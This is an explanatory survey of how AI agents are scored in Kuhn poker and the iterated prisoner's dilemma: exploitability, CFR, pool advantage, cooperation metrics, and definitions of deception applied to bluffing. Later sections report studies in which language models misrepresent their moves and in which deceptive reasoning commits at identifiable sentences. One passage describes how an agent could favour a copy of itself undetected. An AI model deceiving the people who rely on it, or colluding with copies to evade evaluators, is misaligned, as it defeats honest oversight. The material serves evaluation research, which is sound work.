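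The opponent has to change its own play to collect these amounts. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a study of a poker agent trained to exploit weak play, uses two weak test players. The "Nit" bets and calls only with a King. The "Maniac" bets every Jack and King and calls with every Queen. Averaged over the two seats, a best response earns 0.25 units per hand against either one, but an equilibrium strategy earns exactly zero against both.

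This is because the Nit and the Maniac make all their mistakes in the five open decisions, where every choice does equally well against an equilibrium opponent. An equilibrium strategy profits only from plainly bad moves, such as folding a King. An agent that breaks even with the Nit is therefore missing a chance to win, but it may still be impossible to exploit.

### Why a predictable agent plays badly

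An agent that always makes the same move in the same situation sets each of the five probabilities to 0 or 1. That leaves eight plans for the first player and four for the second, and Kuhn calculated the result of all 32 pairings. Against an opponent who knows the plan, the first player's best plan loses 1/6 of a unit per hand, three times the equilibrium loss. The second player's best plan also loses 1/6, although equilibrium play would earn that player 1/18. For example, a first player who always passes at the start, folds Queens and calls with Kings loses 1/6 to an opponent who bluffs with every Jack.

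A language model set to always give its most probable answer is such an agent, provided it sees only the current hand. The moves don't have to be truly random, only unpredictable to the opponent, so a program can use an ordinary random-number generator.

A test that uses only an equilibrium opponent will miss this weakness. Against that opponent, all eight of the first player's plans earn −1/18, the same as perfect play, so an agent that bluffs with every Jack does as well as one that mixes its moves correctly. Detecting the weakness requires an opponent that looks for patterns and responds to them.

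### Why distance from one equilibrium misleads

An evaluator might instead compare an agent's frequencies with those of a reference equilibrium. This works for the second player, whose equilibrium strategy is unique. For the first player it can give the wrong order, as a comparison with the a = 1/3 equilibrium shows:

| First player's strategy | Bets a Jack | Bets a King | Calls with a Queen | Worst-case average |
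|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference equilibrium, a = 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/18 |
| Equilibrium with a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Reference without the bluffs | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/9 |

The strategy in the last row costs 1/18 of a unit per hand although it differs from the reference in only one number, while the equilibrium with a = 0 differs in all three and costs nothing. This equilibrium never bluffs, but it also never bets a King at the start, so the opponent cannot exploit the lack of bluffs. Exploitability measures the loss to a best response, so it gives every equilibrium strategy a score of zero, however much the strategy differs from the reference.

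Standard algorithms for solving games reach different equilibria in this family. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several on Kuhn poker with exact calculations. CFR+ settled on bluffing with 6.8% of Jacks, and R-NaD with 18.0%. By the equilibrium formula, the first player then bets about 20% of its Kings with CFR+ and 54% with R-NaD. An evaluator who treated either strategy as the only correct answer would mark the other down, even though it plays equally well.

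The choice matters somewhat against opponents who make plainly bad moves. Leal tested both solutions against opponents who fold or call too often and found differences of less than 0.02 units per hand. The gap can be much larger against an opponent who always passes and folds. The first player then earns 2a/3 units per hand, which ranges from 0 at a = 0 to 0.22 at a = 1/3.

Murgoci and colleagues state that their reference strategy uses a = 1/3, but they report that it wins 0.067 units per hand in the first seat against the opponent who always folds, which is the result for a = 0.1. Their figures for two other test opponents also fit a = 0.1, so either the description or the calculation is wrong. The error doesn't affect the zero scores against the Nit and the Maniac, which are the same for every a.

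### Other bet sizes and larger games

The family of equilibria exists only because the bet equals the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes, and his solutions give these figures for an ante of 1:

| Size of the bet | Second player bluffs with a Jack | Second player calls with a Queen | First player bets a King at the start | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | Always | −1/60 |
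| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Any frequency | −1/18 |
| 3/2 | 3/7 | 1/7 | Never | −1/28 |
| 2 | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

When the bet is less than the ante, each player has only one equilibrium strategy. An evaluator who wants to compare agents against a single correct answer could therefore set the bet slightly below the ante.

When the bet is twice the ante, the players no longer need to randomize. Suppose the first player always passes, then folds a Queen and calls with a King if the second player bets. Compared with passing, bluffing with a Jack leaves the second player 2 units better off against a Queen and 2 units worse off against a King, so on average the bluff gains nothing. An agent that never bluffs plays this version perfectly, but never bluffing costs it 1/9 of a unit per hand as second player in the standard game. Conclusions about an agent's bluffing therefore depend on the size of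 the bet.

Leduc Hold'em is a common next step. It has six cards, two each of Jack, Queen and King, and players can raise. A second round of betting follows after the dealer turns up a shared card. Murgoci and colleagues numerically computed an equilibrium in which the first player loses about 0.086 chips per hand on average. The game has well over a hundred information sets, so checking results by hand is impractical, but a computer can still calculate a best response exactly.

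### Three players

Three-player Kuhn poker adds a fourth card. Each hand still allows only one bet, and the other two players can each call or fold. The Annual Computer Poker Competition used the three-player game as a test game for several years, according to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

A full set of strategies has 48 probabilities. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, fixed 21 of them by excluding plainly bad moves and found a family of equilibria for the rest. They do not know whether others exist. In every member of the family the first player starts by passing. The second player can then bet with its two weakest cards up to a quarter of the time, and its choice affects only the other two players' results:

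| Second player's bluffing | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | −1/48 | −1/48 | +1/24 |
| Bluffs with a quarter of its weakest two cards | −1/32 | −1/48 | +5/96 |

When the second player bluffs more, the first player's loss rises by half, the third player gains the difference, and the second player's own payoff stays the same. All three are still in equilibrium.

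A second player could therefore favour a copy of itself in the third seat without lowering its own score. To detect this, an evaluator would have to look at how the first player's losses changed with the identity of the third player, because neither the second player's score nor a check that the players were in equilibrium would show it.

Unlike in the two-player game, an equilibrium strategy in the three-player game also does not guarantee a player at least the equilibrium payoff. Szafron and colleagues give a case where the second and third players follow strategies from different equilibria in the family. The second player then loses 1/32 per hand instead of 1/48, although every player is using an equilibrium strategy.

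An agent can do better than equilibrium play by studying its opponents. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) built an agent that starts with an equilibrium strategy, estimates how the other two players behave, and then switches to a best response to its estimate. Against a variety of opponents, it scored significantly higher than agents that kept to exact equilibrium strategies.

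Learning agents may never settle on an equilibrium in this game. In *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2018) studied a version in which a player with the lowest card can never bet or call. He modelled three players who slowly adjust their betting to recent results and found that none of the equilibria was stable. Depending on the pot size, the players' betting frequencies cycled or varied chaotically for long periods. Their average winnings still closely matched those at one equilibrium, so an evaluator who recorded only winnings could mistake constantly shifting play for a settled strategy.

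## Scoring exploitation and cooperation

An agent's winnings depend on its opponents as much as on its own play. Researchers who build poker programs therefore often prefer to measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more than the game value an opponent earns by playing the best response to it. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has no game value to measure from, so evaluators use other scores, such as how often an agent cooperates. These scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

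### Computing a best response

The Caller is a second player in Kuhn poker who calls every bet with a Queen, never bluffs with a Jack and otherwise avoids plain mistakes. A program can find the Caller's exploitability by trying each of the first player's 64 pure strategies on all six deals and keeping the one with the highest average payoff. It doesn't need to try mixed strategies, because a mixture can't earn more on average than the best pure strategy in it.

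By hand it is quicker to go card by card. The table gives the first player's average result against the Caller:

| First player's card | Bets | Passes, then folds to a bet | Passes, then calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −2 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| King | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

The first player's best response to the Caller is to pass and fold with a Jack or Queen and bet with a King. It earns (−1 + 0 + 3/2)/3, or 1/6 of a unit per hand. At equilibrium the first player would earn −1/18, so the Caller's exploitability is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. This example and the others below are original calculations from the rules of the two games, not published results.

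NashConv is the sum of both players' exploitabilities. Suppose the Caller's opponent is the first player from the earlier comparison who follows the a = 1/3 equilibrium but never bluffs. That player's exploitability is 1/18, so the pair has a NashConv of 2/9 + 1/18 = 5/18. Adding what the two best responses earn, 1/6 and 1/9, gives the same total because the game value cancels out. An evaluator can therefore calculate NashConv without knowing the game value, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. However, the total alone doesn't show that the Caller accounts for four-fifths of it.

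Researchers use these names inconsistently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and learning algorithms, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, or 5/36 in this example. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses the same word for the undivided sum, and *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the sum "total exploitability". Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, had to convert published results to one definition before checking them. Two papers can report figures for identical strategies that differ by a factor of two.

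An exact calculation requires the agent's probability of making each move in each information set. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities for a language model by presenting each of the twelve information sets many times and counting the answers. With 400 trials per set, or 4,800 queries in all, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. Even small errors will make a perfect player look exploitable, because exploitability cannot be negative. If an evaluator measures an equilibrium second player's bluffing rate as 36% instead of 33.3%, the player appears to have an exploitability of about 0.009. The method also assumes that the agent ignores earlier hands; otherwise, every different history creates another situation to test.

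### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For games too large to solve by hand, the reference strategy usually comes from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays both sides and keeps a running total of regret for each move in each information set. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by making that move instead of following its current strategy.

1. Both players start by giving every legal move the same probability.
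2. In each information set, the program calculates what each move would earn against the opponent's current strategy. It weights the possible hidden positions by how likely the cards and the opponent's moves are to lead there, and leaves out the player's own earlier choices. This is the "counterfactual" part: it supposes that the player had tried to reach that point.
3. From each move's earnings, the program subtracts the average earnings of the player's current mix, and adds the difference to that move's total.
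4. In the next iteration, the player chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it gives all moves the same probability again.
5. At the end, the program averages the strategies from all iterations. The average approaches an equilibrium, even though the strategy in the last iteration may not.

In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the second player holds a Jack and the first player has passed. The first player folds to a bluff half the time, so bluffing averages (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2, while passing always loses 1. The second player currently bluffs half the time and passes half the time, which averages −3/4. Before weighting, bluffing therefore has a regret of +1/4 and passing has a regret of −1/4, so in the next iteration the second player bluffs with every Jack. If the first player then starts calling more often, the regret for bluffing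 falls, and over many iterations the average bluffing rate approaches one in three.

A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so a move that did badly early on can return sooner. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average. Rawat ran both methods on Kuhn poker and found the exact best responses by enumerating pure strategies. The figures are NashConv, in units per hand:

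| Iterations | Plain CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0466 | 0.0216 |
| 500 | 0.0244 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0130 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0076 |

Both final figures are tiny compared with the Caller's 2/9, so either strategy would serve as a reference for most purposes, but the method can do better. Rawat notes that the error of CFR+ is usually inversely proportional to the number of iterations. Increasing the iterations from 500 to 2,000 should then have cut the error by three-quarters, but it fell by less than a quarter. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), which scores individual decisions by language models, used a CFR+ reference for Kuhn poker with an exploitability of 0.0044% of the largest payoff, by the halved definition. If the largest payoff is 2 units, that is about 0.00009 per hand. Rawat's CFR+ result is 0.0038 by the same definition, roughly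 40 times as much. Readers can therefore tell little about the quality of a reference from the use of CFR+ unless the evaluator also reports its exploitability.

Rawat also tried fictitious play, an older method in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average strategy so far. It stopped improving at a NashConv of 0.33 because the implementation treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the opponent had done. Opponents bet more often with a King than with a Jack, so a player facing a bet should treat a King as more likely. The weighting in step 2 of CFR makes this adjustment.

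### Why an equilibrium opponent misses mistakes

An evaluator with a reference strategy could have the agent play against it and record the losses, but this test would not reveal the Caller's mistakes. The Caller earns 1/18 of a unit per hand against any equilibrium first player, the same as an equilibrium second player would. Like the Nit and the Maniac, it makes mistakes only in decisions where every choice does equally well against an equilibrium opponent.

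An opponent has to leave equilibrium to profit from the Caller, and risks being exploited in turn. The best response in the first table never bluffs and folds every Queen to a bet, so a second player who bluffed with every Jack and folded every Queen would win 1/3 of a unit per hand against it.

The same thing happens in larger games. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, using a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not aim for equilibrium. A CFR+ strategy won 0.72 per hand from the agent in each seat, or 1.44 across both. Best responses would have won 4.78 across both seats. The same total for random play, called its NashConv, is 4.74, so training left the agent slightly more exploitable than random play.

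Tournaments between similar programs can be just as misleading. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined leading entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including two of that year's top three. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches with one another (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Lisý and Bowling played the programs against a simple search that looks one move ahead and assumes no more betting afterwards. The search won several big blinds per hand, whereas a program that folded every hand would have lost only 0.75.

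### Pool advantage and its blind spot

Arumugam and colleagues use a substitute for exploitability when they train language models. They play the agent against a fixed list of hostile opponents, subtract a "fair" payoff from what each opponent earns, and average the results:

pool advantage = average over the pool of (opponent's payoff − fair payoff)

They acknowledge that this is not worst-case exploitability, although the paper often calls it exploitability. In Kuhn poker they describe the fair payoff only as "ante-only". The game value is a clearer baseline, and with it the Caller's results against three possible opponents are:

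| First player | Average against the Caller | Advantage over the game value |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | −1/18 | 0 |
| Bets every hand at the start | −1/3 | −5/18 |
| Best response | +1/6 | +2/9 |

If the pool consists of the equilibrium player and the constant bettor, the average advantage is −5/36, and an evaluator would conclude that nobody can exploit the Caller. But the constant bettor's aggression only works against players who fold too much, whereas the Caller calls too much. Against a second player who folds every Queen, for example, the constant bettor gains 1/18 over the game value.

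Adding the best response to the pool doesn't solve the problem. The average rises only to −1/54, even though one opponent now wins 2/9 more than it should. Arumugam and colleagues claim that if the average is zero, no opponent in the pool can profit from the agent. This holds only if no opponent has a negative advantage. They average each opponent's results separately so that a strong performance against one won't mask a weakness against another, but giving every opponent equal weight doesn't prevent this. The evaluator should report the largest advantage in the pool. Here that would be 2/9, which is correct only because the pool includes the best response.

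Where an exact calculation is impractical, evaluators can search for a damaging opponent rather than choose opponents in advance. Timbers and colleagues keep the tested agent fixed and train a second agent to beat it. In Leduc Hold'em, this method recovered 93% of the tested agent's NashConv. Such results are lower bounds, since a better opponent might exist. Different searches also find different weaknesses. In a large version of Texas hold'em, the trained opponent found 69% of the possible winnings against a player who always calls, while Lisý and Bowling's one-move search found 99%. Against a player who moves at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the one-move search 65%. Evaluators can therefore run several searches and report the highest figure. Kuhn poker doesn't require a search, because a few thousand queries are enough for a direct estimate.

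Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the agent. For a deployed agent, this may matter more than the worst case, since ordinary opponents will find some weaknesses by accident and might never find others.

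### Scoring the dilemma without a game value

In poker, whatever a best-responding opponent gains comes from the agent, but in the dilemma a best response can help both players. The best response to tit-for-tat, for example, is to cooperate until the last round.

One could still measure how far an agent can fall below its security level of 1 point a round. Over eight rounds, always-defect cannot fall below it, while tit-for-tat can score 7 points instead of 8. Another possible measure is NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. For an eight-round match of known length, this is 0 for two players who always defect, 4 for two tit-for-tat players, and 32 for two who always cooperate. By both measures, permanent defection therefore looks like the safest way to play.

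A table of complete matches is more informative. Each cell gives the points over eight rounds, with the player on the left first:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 24, 24 | 0, 40 | 24, 24 |
| Always defect | 40, 0 | 8, 8 | 12, 7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 24, 24 | 7, 12 | 24, 24 |

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat have identical results in the first and third columns. Both cooperate in every round and earn 24 points against themselves and each other, so an evaluator who tests agents only in self-play or with cooperative partners cannot tell them apart. Against a defector, always-cooperate scores nothing in eight rounds while the defector scores 40. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and the defector wins the match 12–7.

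No strategy that opens with cooperation can do better than tit-for-tat in that column. The defector takes a 5-point lead in round one, and the agent can't recover any of it because the defector never cooperates. Each further round in which the agent cooperates adds another 5 points to the lead. The smallest possible lead is therefore 5/8, or 0.625 points per round.

This affects how pool advantage works in the dilemma. Arumugam and colleagues define it in two ways. Their formula subtracts the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 from the opponent's payoff, while their list of metrics describes the extra payoff that opponents earn over the agent. Against a pool containing only always-defect, the definitions give these scores per round, where lower is supposed to be safer:

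| Agent | Opponent's payoff minus 3 | Opponent's payoff minus the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Always defect | −2 | 0 |

The published scores for the dilemma go up to 5. The formula can't give more than 2 with the usual payoffs, so the scores presumably use the other definition. Under that definition, an agent scores zero against a defector only if it defects from the first round, before it has any reason to. A training method that rewards lower scores would encourage this early defection unless another part of the reward discouraged it.

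### What the common scores reward

Cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates, and joint payoff is the two players' combined points. Payoff difference is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Reciprocity can be measured as the agent's cooperation rate after the opponent cooperated, minus its rate after the opponent defected. Averaged over the three opponents in the eight-round table, with reciprocity counted over all three matches together, the scores are:

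| Score | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Joint payoff | 45.3 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| Own payoff | 16.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Payoff difference | −13.3 | +15.0 | −1.7 |
| Reciprocity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that never protects itself has the highest cooperation rate. Tit-for-tat loses 29 percentage points because it stops cooperating with a defector, which most people would consider sensible.

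Joint payoff has the same bias. When a defector exploits an unconditional cooperator, the pair earns 40 points, all of which go to the defector. When tit-for-tat resists the same defector, the pair earns only 19. Joint payoff therefore ranks the first outcome higher. An evaluator who uses joint payoff should also report how the players split the total.

Scoring agents by their own payoff favours always-defect here only because of the opponents in the pool. If a second tit-for-tat opponent is added, tit-for-tat averages 19.75 points and always-defect averages 18. As in the tournaments, the ranking depends largely on which opponents are chosen.

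Payoff difference directly rewards exploitation. Arumugam and colleagues also report a scaled version, normalised relative advantage, from the GTBench benchmark for language models. For each opponent, it divides the payoff difference by the two players' combined points. An agent that always defects against an unconditional cooperator gets +1, the highest possible score, while two agents that cooperate in every round get 0. This ranking makes sense for a competition, but a safety evaluator would want mutual cooperation to score higher than exploitation.

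Reciprocity is the only one of the five measures that ranks tit-for-tat first. However, it can't distinguish always-cooperate from always-defect, because neither responds to what the opponent does. It also gives credit to Press and Dyson's extortioner with factor 3, which cooperates more often after the opponent cooperates, whatever its own previous move was. The measure needs opponents that both cooperate and defect, or one of its two rates will have no data.

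### Being exploited and exploiting others

An agent that exploits every opponent first can avoid being exploited itself. Pool advantage does not measure this exploitation, because it counts only what hostile opponents gain. Always-defect has a perfect pool advantage of zero even though it earns 40 points against an unconditional cooperator, which earns none.

Arumugam and colleagues partly cover this with a separate penalty for falling short of the highest joint payoff. However, the penalty for exploitation is small, because an exploiter and its victim together earn 5 points a round, only a sixth less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, even though the victim earns nothing. The penalty is also the same whether the tested agent is the exploiter or the victim.

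Two separate figures make the difference visible. The first is how far the agent falls behind a defector, and the second is how far it gets ahead of an unconditional cooperator:

| Agent | Points behind always-defect | Points ahead of always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 |

If an evaluator averaged the two columns, always-cooperate and always-defect would both score 20, so the average would not distinguish a victim from an exploiter.

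Even this pair of figures is the same for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which never cooperates again after its opponent defects. Both finish 5 points behind a defector and level with a cooperator. Their scores differ against an opponent that defects only in round three. Tit-for-tat retaliates once and the match ends 23–23. Grim trigger defects for the last five rounds, although the opponent has gone back to cooperating, and wins 31–11. An unconditional cooperator loses to the same opponent, 21–26. Grim trigger's 20-point lead looks much like exploitation, but whether an evaluator should count it as such depends on how much punishment one defection deserves.

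## Bluffing, lying and the measurement of deception

In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff by betting with a Jack when the opponent holds a Queen. This bluff is deceptive under some researchers' definitions of deception but not others.

### Three definitions and one hand

Ward and co-authors proposed one definition in 2023. In the version used in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

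1. S intentionally causes T's decision
2. T has a false belief about the proposition
3. S does not believe the proposition

The definition treats belief and intention only in terms of behaviour, so researchers can apply it to a program without looking inside it. In the paper's example, a weak army defends its position as a strong one would, to keep the enemy from attacking. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat instead, which shows that it defends in order to prevent an attack.

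In the poker hand, the proposition is "the first player has a King". The first player knows this is false and bets to make the second player fold. If the second player were certain to call, the first player would pass and lose 1 unit instead of 2. If the second player folds, it acts as it would if it knew the first player had a King, so all three conditions hold. If it calls, the attempt to deceive has failed.

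Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, define deception without reference to intention, because researchers don't agree on whether language models have intentions. Under their definition, adapted from the study of animal behaviour, a signal is deceptive if it conveys something false and the sender benefits when a trusting receiver acts on it. If a bet means "I have a King", then betting with a Jack is deceptive, because a trusting opponent would fold a Queen and the first player would profit. The bluff is deceptive even if the actual opponent calls.

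A third definition of deception requires an explicit false claim. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use it for a card game in which players announce what they are playing. A player who bets in Kuhn poker makes no explicit claim about their card, so under this definition the bet can't be deceptive.

| Definition | If the Queen folds | If the Queen calls |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally caused false belief | Deception | Failed attempt |
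| False signal that benefits the sender if trusted | Deception, if a bet means a King | Deception, if a bet means a King |
| Explicit false claim | Not deception | Not deception |

### What the opponent believes after a bet

The second player also knows that people bluff. In the equilibrium with a = 1/3, the first player bets every King and one Jack in three. Before the bet, a second player with a Queen considers the Jack and the King equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a Jack after the bet:

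P(Jack | bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

This belief is correct on average, because a quarter of the bets that a Queen faces come from Jacks. The fraction is the same in every other equilibrium where the first player bluffs, because that player always bets Kings three times as often as Jacks.

In this hand, though, the bluff made the second player's belief less accurate, lowering the probability that player assigned to the true card from 1/2 to 1/4. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate misleads the opponent about some individual cards, but not about how often bets are bluffs.

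The second player calls with a Queen one time in three, so twelve bets against a Queen have these results on average:

| | Queen folds | Queen calls |
|---|---|---|
| First player has a Jack | 2 | 1 |
| First player has a King | 6 | 3 |

These numbers show a problem with judging belief by behaviour. When the second player calls a King with a Queen, it acts as though the first player held a Jack. The first player knew it had a King and wanted the call. An evaluator who infers belief from each move separately would therefore count the three called value bets as deception, along with the two successful bluffs. The evaluator could avoid this by measuring probabilities instead, since a bet with a King makes the second player's belief more accurate, raising the probability of the true card from 1/2 to 3/4.

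The opponent's beliefs are wrong on average only when it misjudges the player's strategy. Suppose the first player starts betting every Jack while the opponent still expects it to bet only one in three. Half of the bets against a Queen now come from Jacks, but the opponent assumes that only a quarter do. An agent could cause this error by bluffing rarely for many hands and then bluffing every time. Deliberately building false trust is closer to ordinary deception than a single bluff.

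### Whether permission matters

The main reason not to count a bluff as deception is that both players have agreed to a game in which bets needn't reflect the cards held, and neither has promised to be truthful. The opponent can allow for bluffs when deciding whether to call, and in equilibrium it correctly anticipates how often they occur.

The counterargument is that people who agree to be misled can still be misled. A magician's audience, for example, buys tickets to be fooled and is still fooled. On this view, the rules of poker make bluffing acceptable, but the bluffer is still trying to profit from the opponent's mistake about the card.

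The second view seems the better description for a safety evaluator, but it doesn't make bluffing a safety failure. Harm depends more on whether the other party reasonably relies on the signal. A seller expects a purchasing agent to open with a low offer. If the agent invents a rival offer, the seller may rely on a false statement it can't check.

### What a bluffing rate can show

An agent's bluffing rate shows how well it conceals its cards. If the first player bets every King, a second player with a Queen learns the following from a bet:

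| First player bluffs with | Probability of a Jack after a bet |
|---|---|
| No Jacks | 0 |
| One Jack in three | 1/4 |
| Every Jack | 1/2 |

If the agent never bluffs, a bet reveals that it holds the King. If it also bets every Jack, a bet doesn't reveal which of the two cards it holds, but an opponent who notices can profit by calling. Betting about one Jack in three, with no pattern that the opponent can predict, shows that the agent can both conceal its card and randomise.

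Bluffing too rarely and bluffing too often both cost a player money, so a developer who penalised every bluff, or rewarded every one, would train the agent to play badly.

Agents can also learn to bluff just by being trained to win. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly by having it play Liar's Poker against itself. Players in that game bid on how many times a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands. If all the others challenge a player's bid, that player may bid once more. In three-player games, Solly made these second bids in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each of its expert human opponents, and it used them to bluff more than the humans did. It also won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two OpenAI models that generally assumed nobody was bluffing. That assumption may have helped Solly, but Solly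 and the models also differed in how well they calculated probabilities.

A bluffing rate alone can't show why an agent bets its Jacks. The agent might be trying to make its opponent fold, or it might have misunderstood the rules. An evaluator can test this by telling the agent that its next opponent calls every bet. An agent that bluffs to get folds should stop, while one that bets by mistake will probably continue.

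Taylor and Bergen used contrasts of this kind to test 18 language models in two-player games. The model chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. The other player moved either after reading the message, when a lie could help the model, or before, when a lie could achieve nothing. They also compared a competitive game, a cooperative game and one where every payoff was zero. Every model misrepresented its move in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more when it was useful. Models that reasoned better tended to misrepresent their moves more often. This pattern is hard to explain as random error, although the correlation doesn't show that better reasoning causes deception.

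An agent's bluffing rate does not show whether it would mislead someone who depends on its honesty. Two agents could both bluff with a Jack one time in three, but when their users ask afterwards which card they held, one might answer truthfully and the other might lie. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask that question and compare the answers with the cards.

### Scoring bluffs from stated reasoning

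Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, try to measure intent as well as betting. They had seven language models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones and can bet any amount. One of their nine scores covers "bluffing and deception". They count a bet or raise as a bluff if, after the first three shared cards appear, the player has less than a 35% estimated chance of winning. The score is:

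0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × texture + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak-call rate / bluffing rate)

| Part | Meaning | Value for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of bluffs after which every remaining opponent folded | 4/6 |
| Intent | Share of bluffs that a language model judged intentional | 6/6 |
| Texture | Share of bluffs made when the shared cards favoured bluffing | 5/6 |
| Weak-call rate | Share of calls made with less than a 35% chance of winning | 0.105 |
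| Bluffing rate | Share of bets and raises that were bluffs | 0.055 |

xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.83, the highest of the seven. That score is based on only six bluffs, and Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence. If opponents had called two more of the bluffs, the score would have dropped to 0.69.

Success has the largest weight, but it depends heavily on the opponent. In Kuhn poker, a first player using the same strategy throughout will find that bluffs work one time in three against an equilibrium opponent, half the time against a player who always folds a Queen, and never against one who always calls with a Queen.

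The judge receives the agent's cards, bet and written reasoning, and decides whether the agent showed awareness that its hand was weak. An agent can show this awareness without intending to mislead, for example by betting a weak hand and saying that the next card could improve it. The judge is also a small version of GPT-5.4, one of the competitors, although the paper describes the judge as coming from a model family excluded from the competition.

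The texture part hardly separates good bluffs from random ones. Shared cards count as favourable if they include an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if none is higher than nine. By direct count, about 83% of all possible sets of three shared cards qualify, as do about 95% of complete sets of five. Grok's five out of six is what one would expect if it bluffed without looking at the shared cards.

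The last part of the formula goes down as bluffing becomes more common. If Grok had bluffed twice as often with the same results, its score would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.75. A model that never bluffs can still get 0.15.

Kuhn poker avoids several of these problems because betting with a Jack is always a bluff and the correct bluffing frequencies are known, but it doesn't make intent easier to judge from written reasoning. A high score in either game mainly measures skill, so a safety evaluator would need a separate reason to treat it as a warning.

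### A game with false claims

The card game Bluff lets an evaluator check statements directly. In Merrill and Srivastava's two-player version, the active player puts cards face down and claims they are all of a particular rank. The opponent can then challenge or pass. A move is deceptive if at least one of the cards doesn't match the claim. The player may put down no cards, so it never has to lie.

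To find the point at which a model becomes committed to deceiving, Merrill and Srivastava used this game and four other settings: giving directions in a maze, recommending investments, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. They gave four open models the same situation repeatedly, without telling them to deceive, and kept one honest and one deceptive response. They then cut off each response's written reasoning after selected sentences and had the model continue from there 50 times. For example, if 10 of the 50 continuations were deceptive when the reasoning stopped just before a sentence, and 35 were when it stopped just after, that sentence raised the rate of deception from 20% to 70%.

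The researchers define a commitment point as a sentence that raises the rate by more than 30 percentage points. In Bluff, between 26% and 44% of the deceptive responses had one, depending on the model, so in most cases the researchers found no single sentence that marked a sharp turn towards deception. The study can't show how often models lie in Bluff, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses.

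The more important result for evaluators is evidence that lying in a game has something in common with lying elsewhere. The researchers identified small groups of attention heads, components that move information between words, that contributed to deceptive commitments in Bluff. Replacing their activity with activity from honest continuations made the sentence committing to deception 46–75% less likely in Bluff. Although the heads were chosen using only Bluff, the same intervention made such sentences 31–77% less likely in the other settings. Replacing the activity of randomly chosen heads usually had an effect below 15%.

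This suggests that a model may use some of the same components to lie about cards and to mislead a customer, but it doesn't show that a model that lies more in Bluff will also lie more to customers. When the researchers let one model write freely after briefly adjusting these heads, its average deception rate fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. They also label some honest mistakes as deceptive. In the maze, they label any recommendation that isn't on a shortest path as deceptive, and they acknowledge that this confuses poor directions with deceptive ones. They would also label a model deceptive if it misread its own hand in Bluff.

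### Broken promises in the dilemma

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, players have no private information to lie about. If they can send messages before each move, they can lie about what they are about to do, and an evaluator can compare each promise with the move that follows.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a repeated dilemma with chat, in which people played against an AI or against each other. Players kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. Counting broken promises and unexecuted threats together as broken commitments would combine opposite effects on the other player. A player who cooperates gets 0 points instead of 3 when the opponent breaks a promise to cooperate, but 3 instead of 0 when the opponent doesn't carry out a threat to defect.

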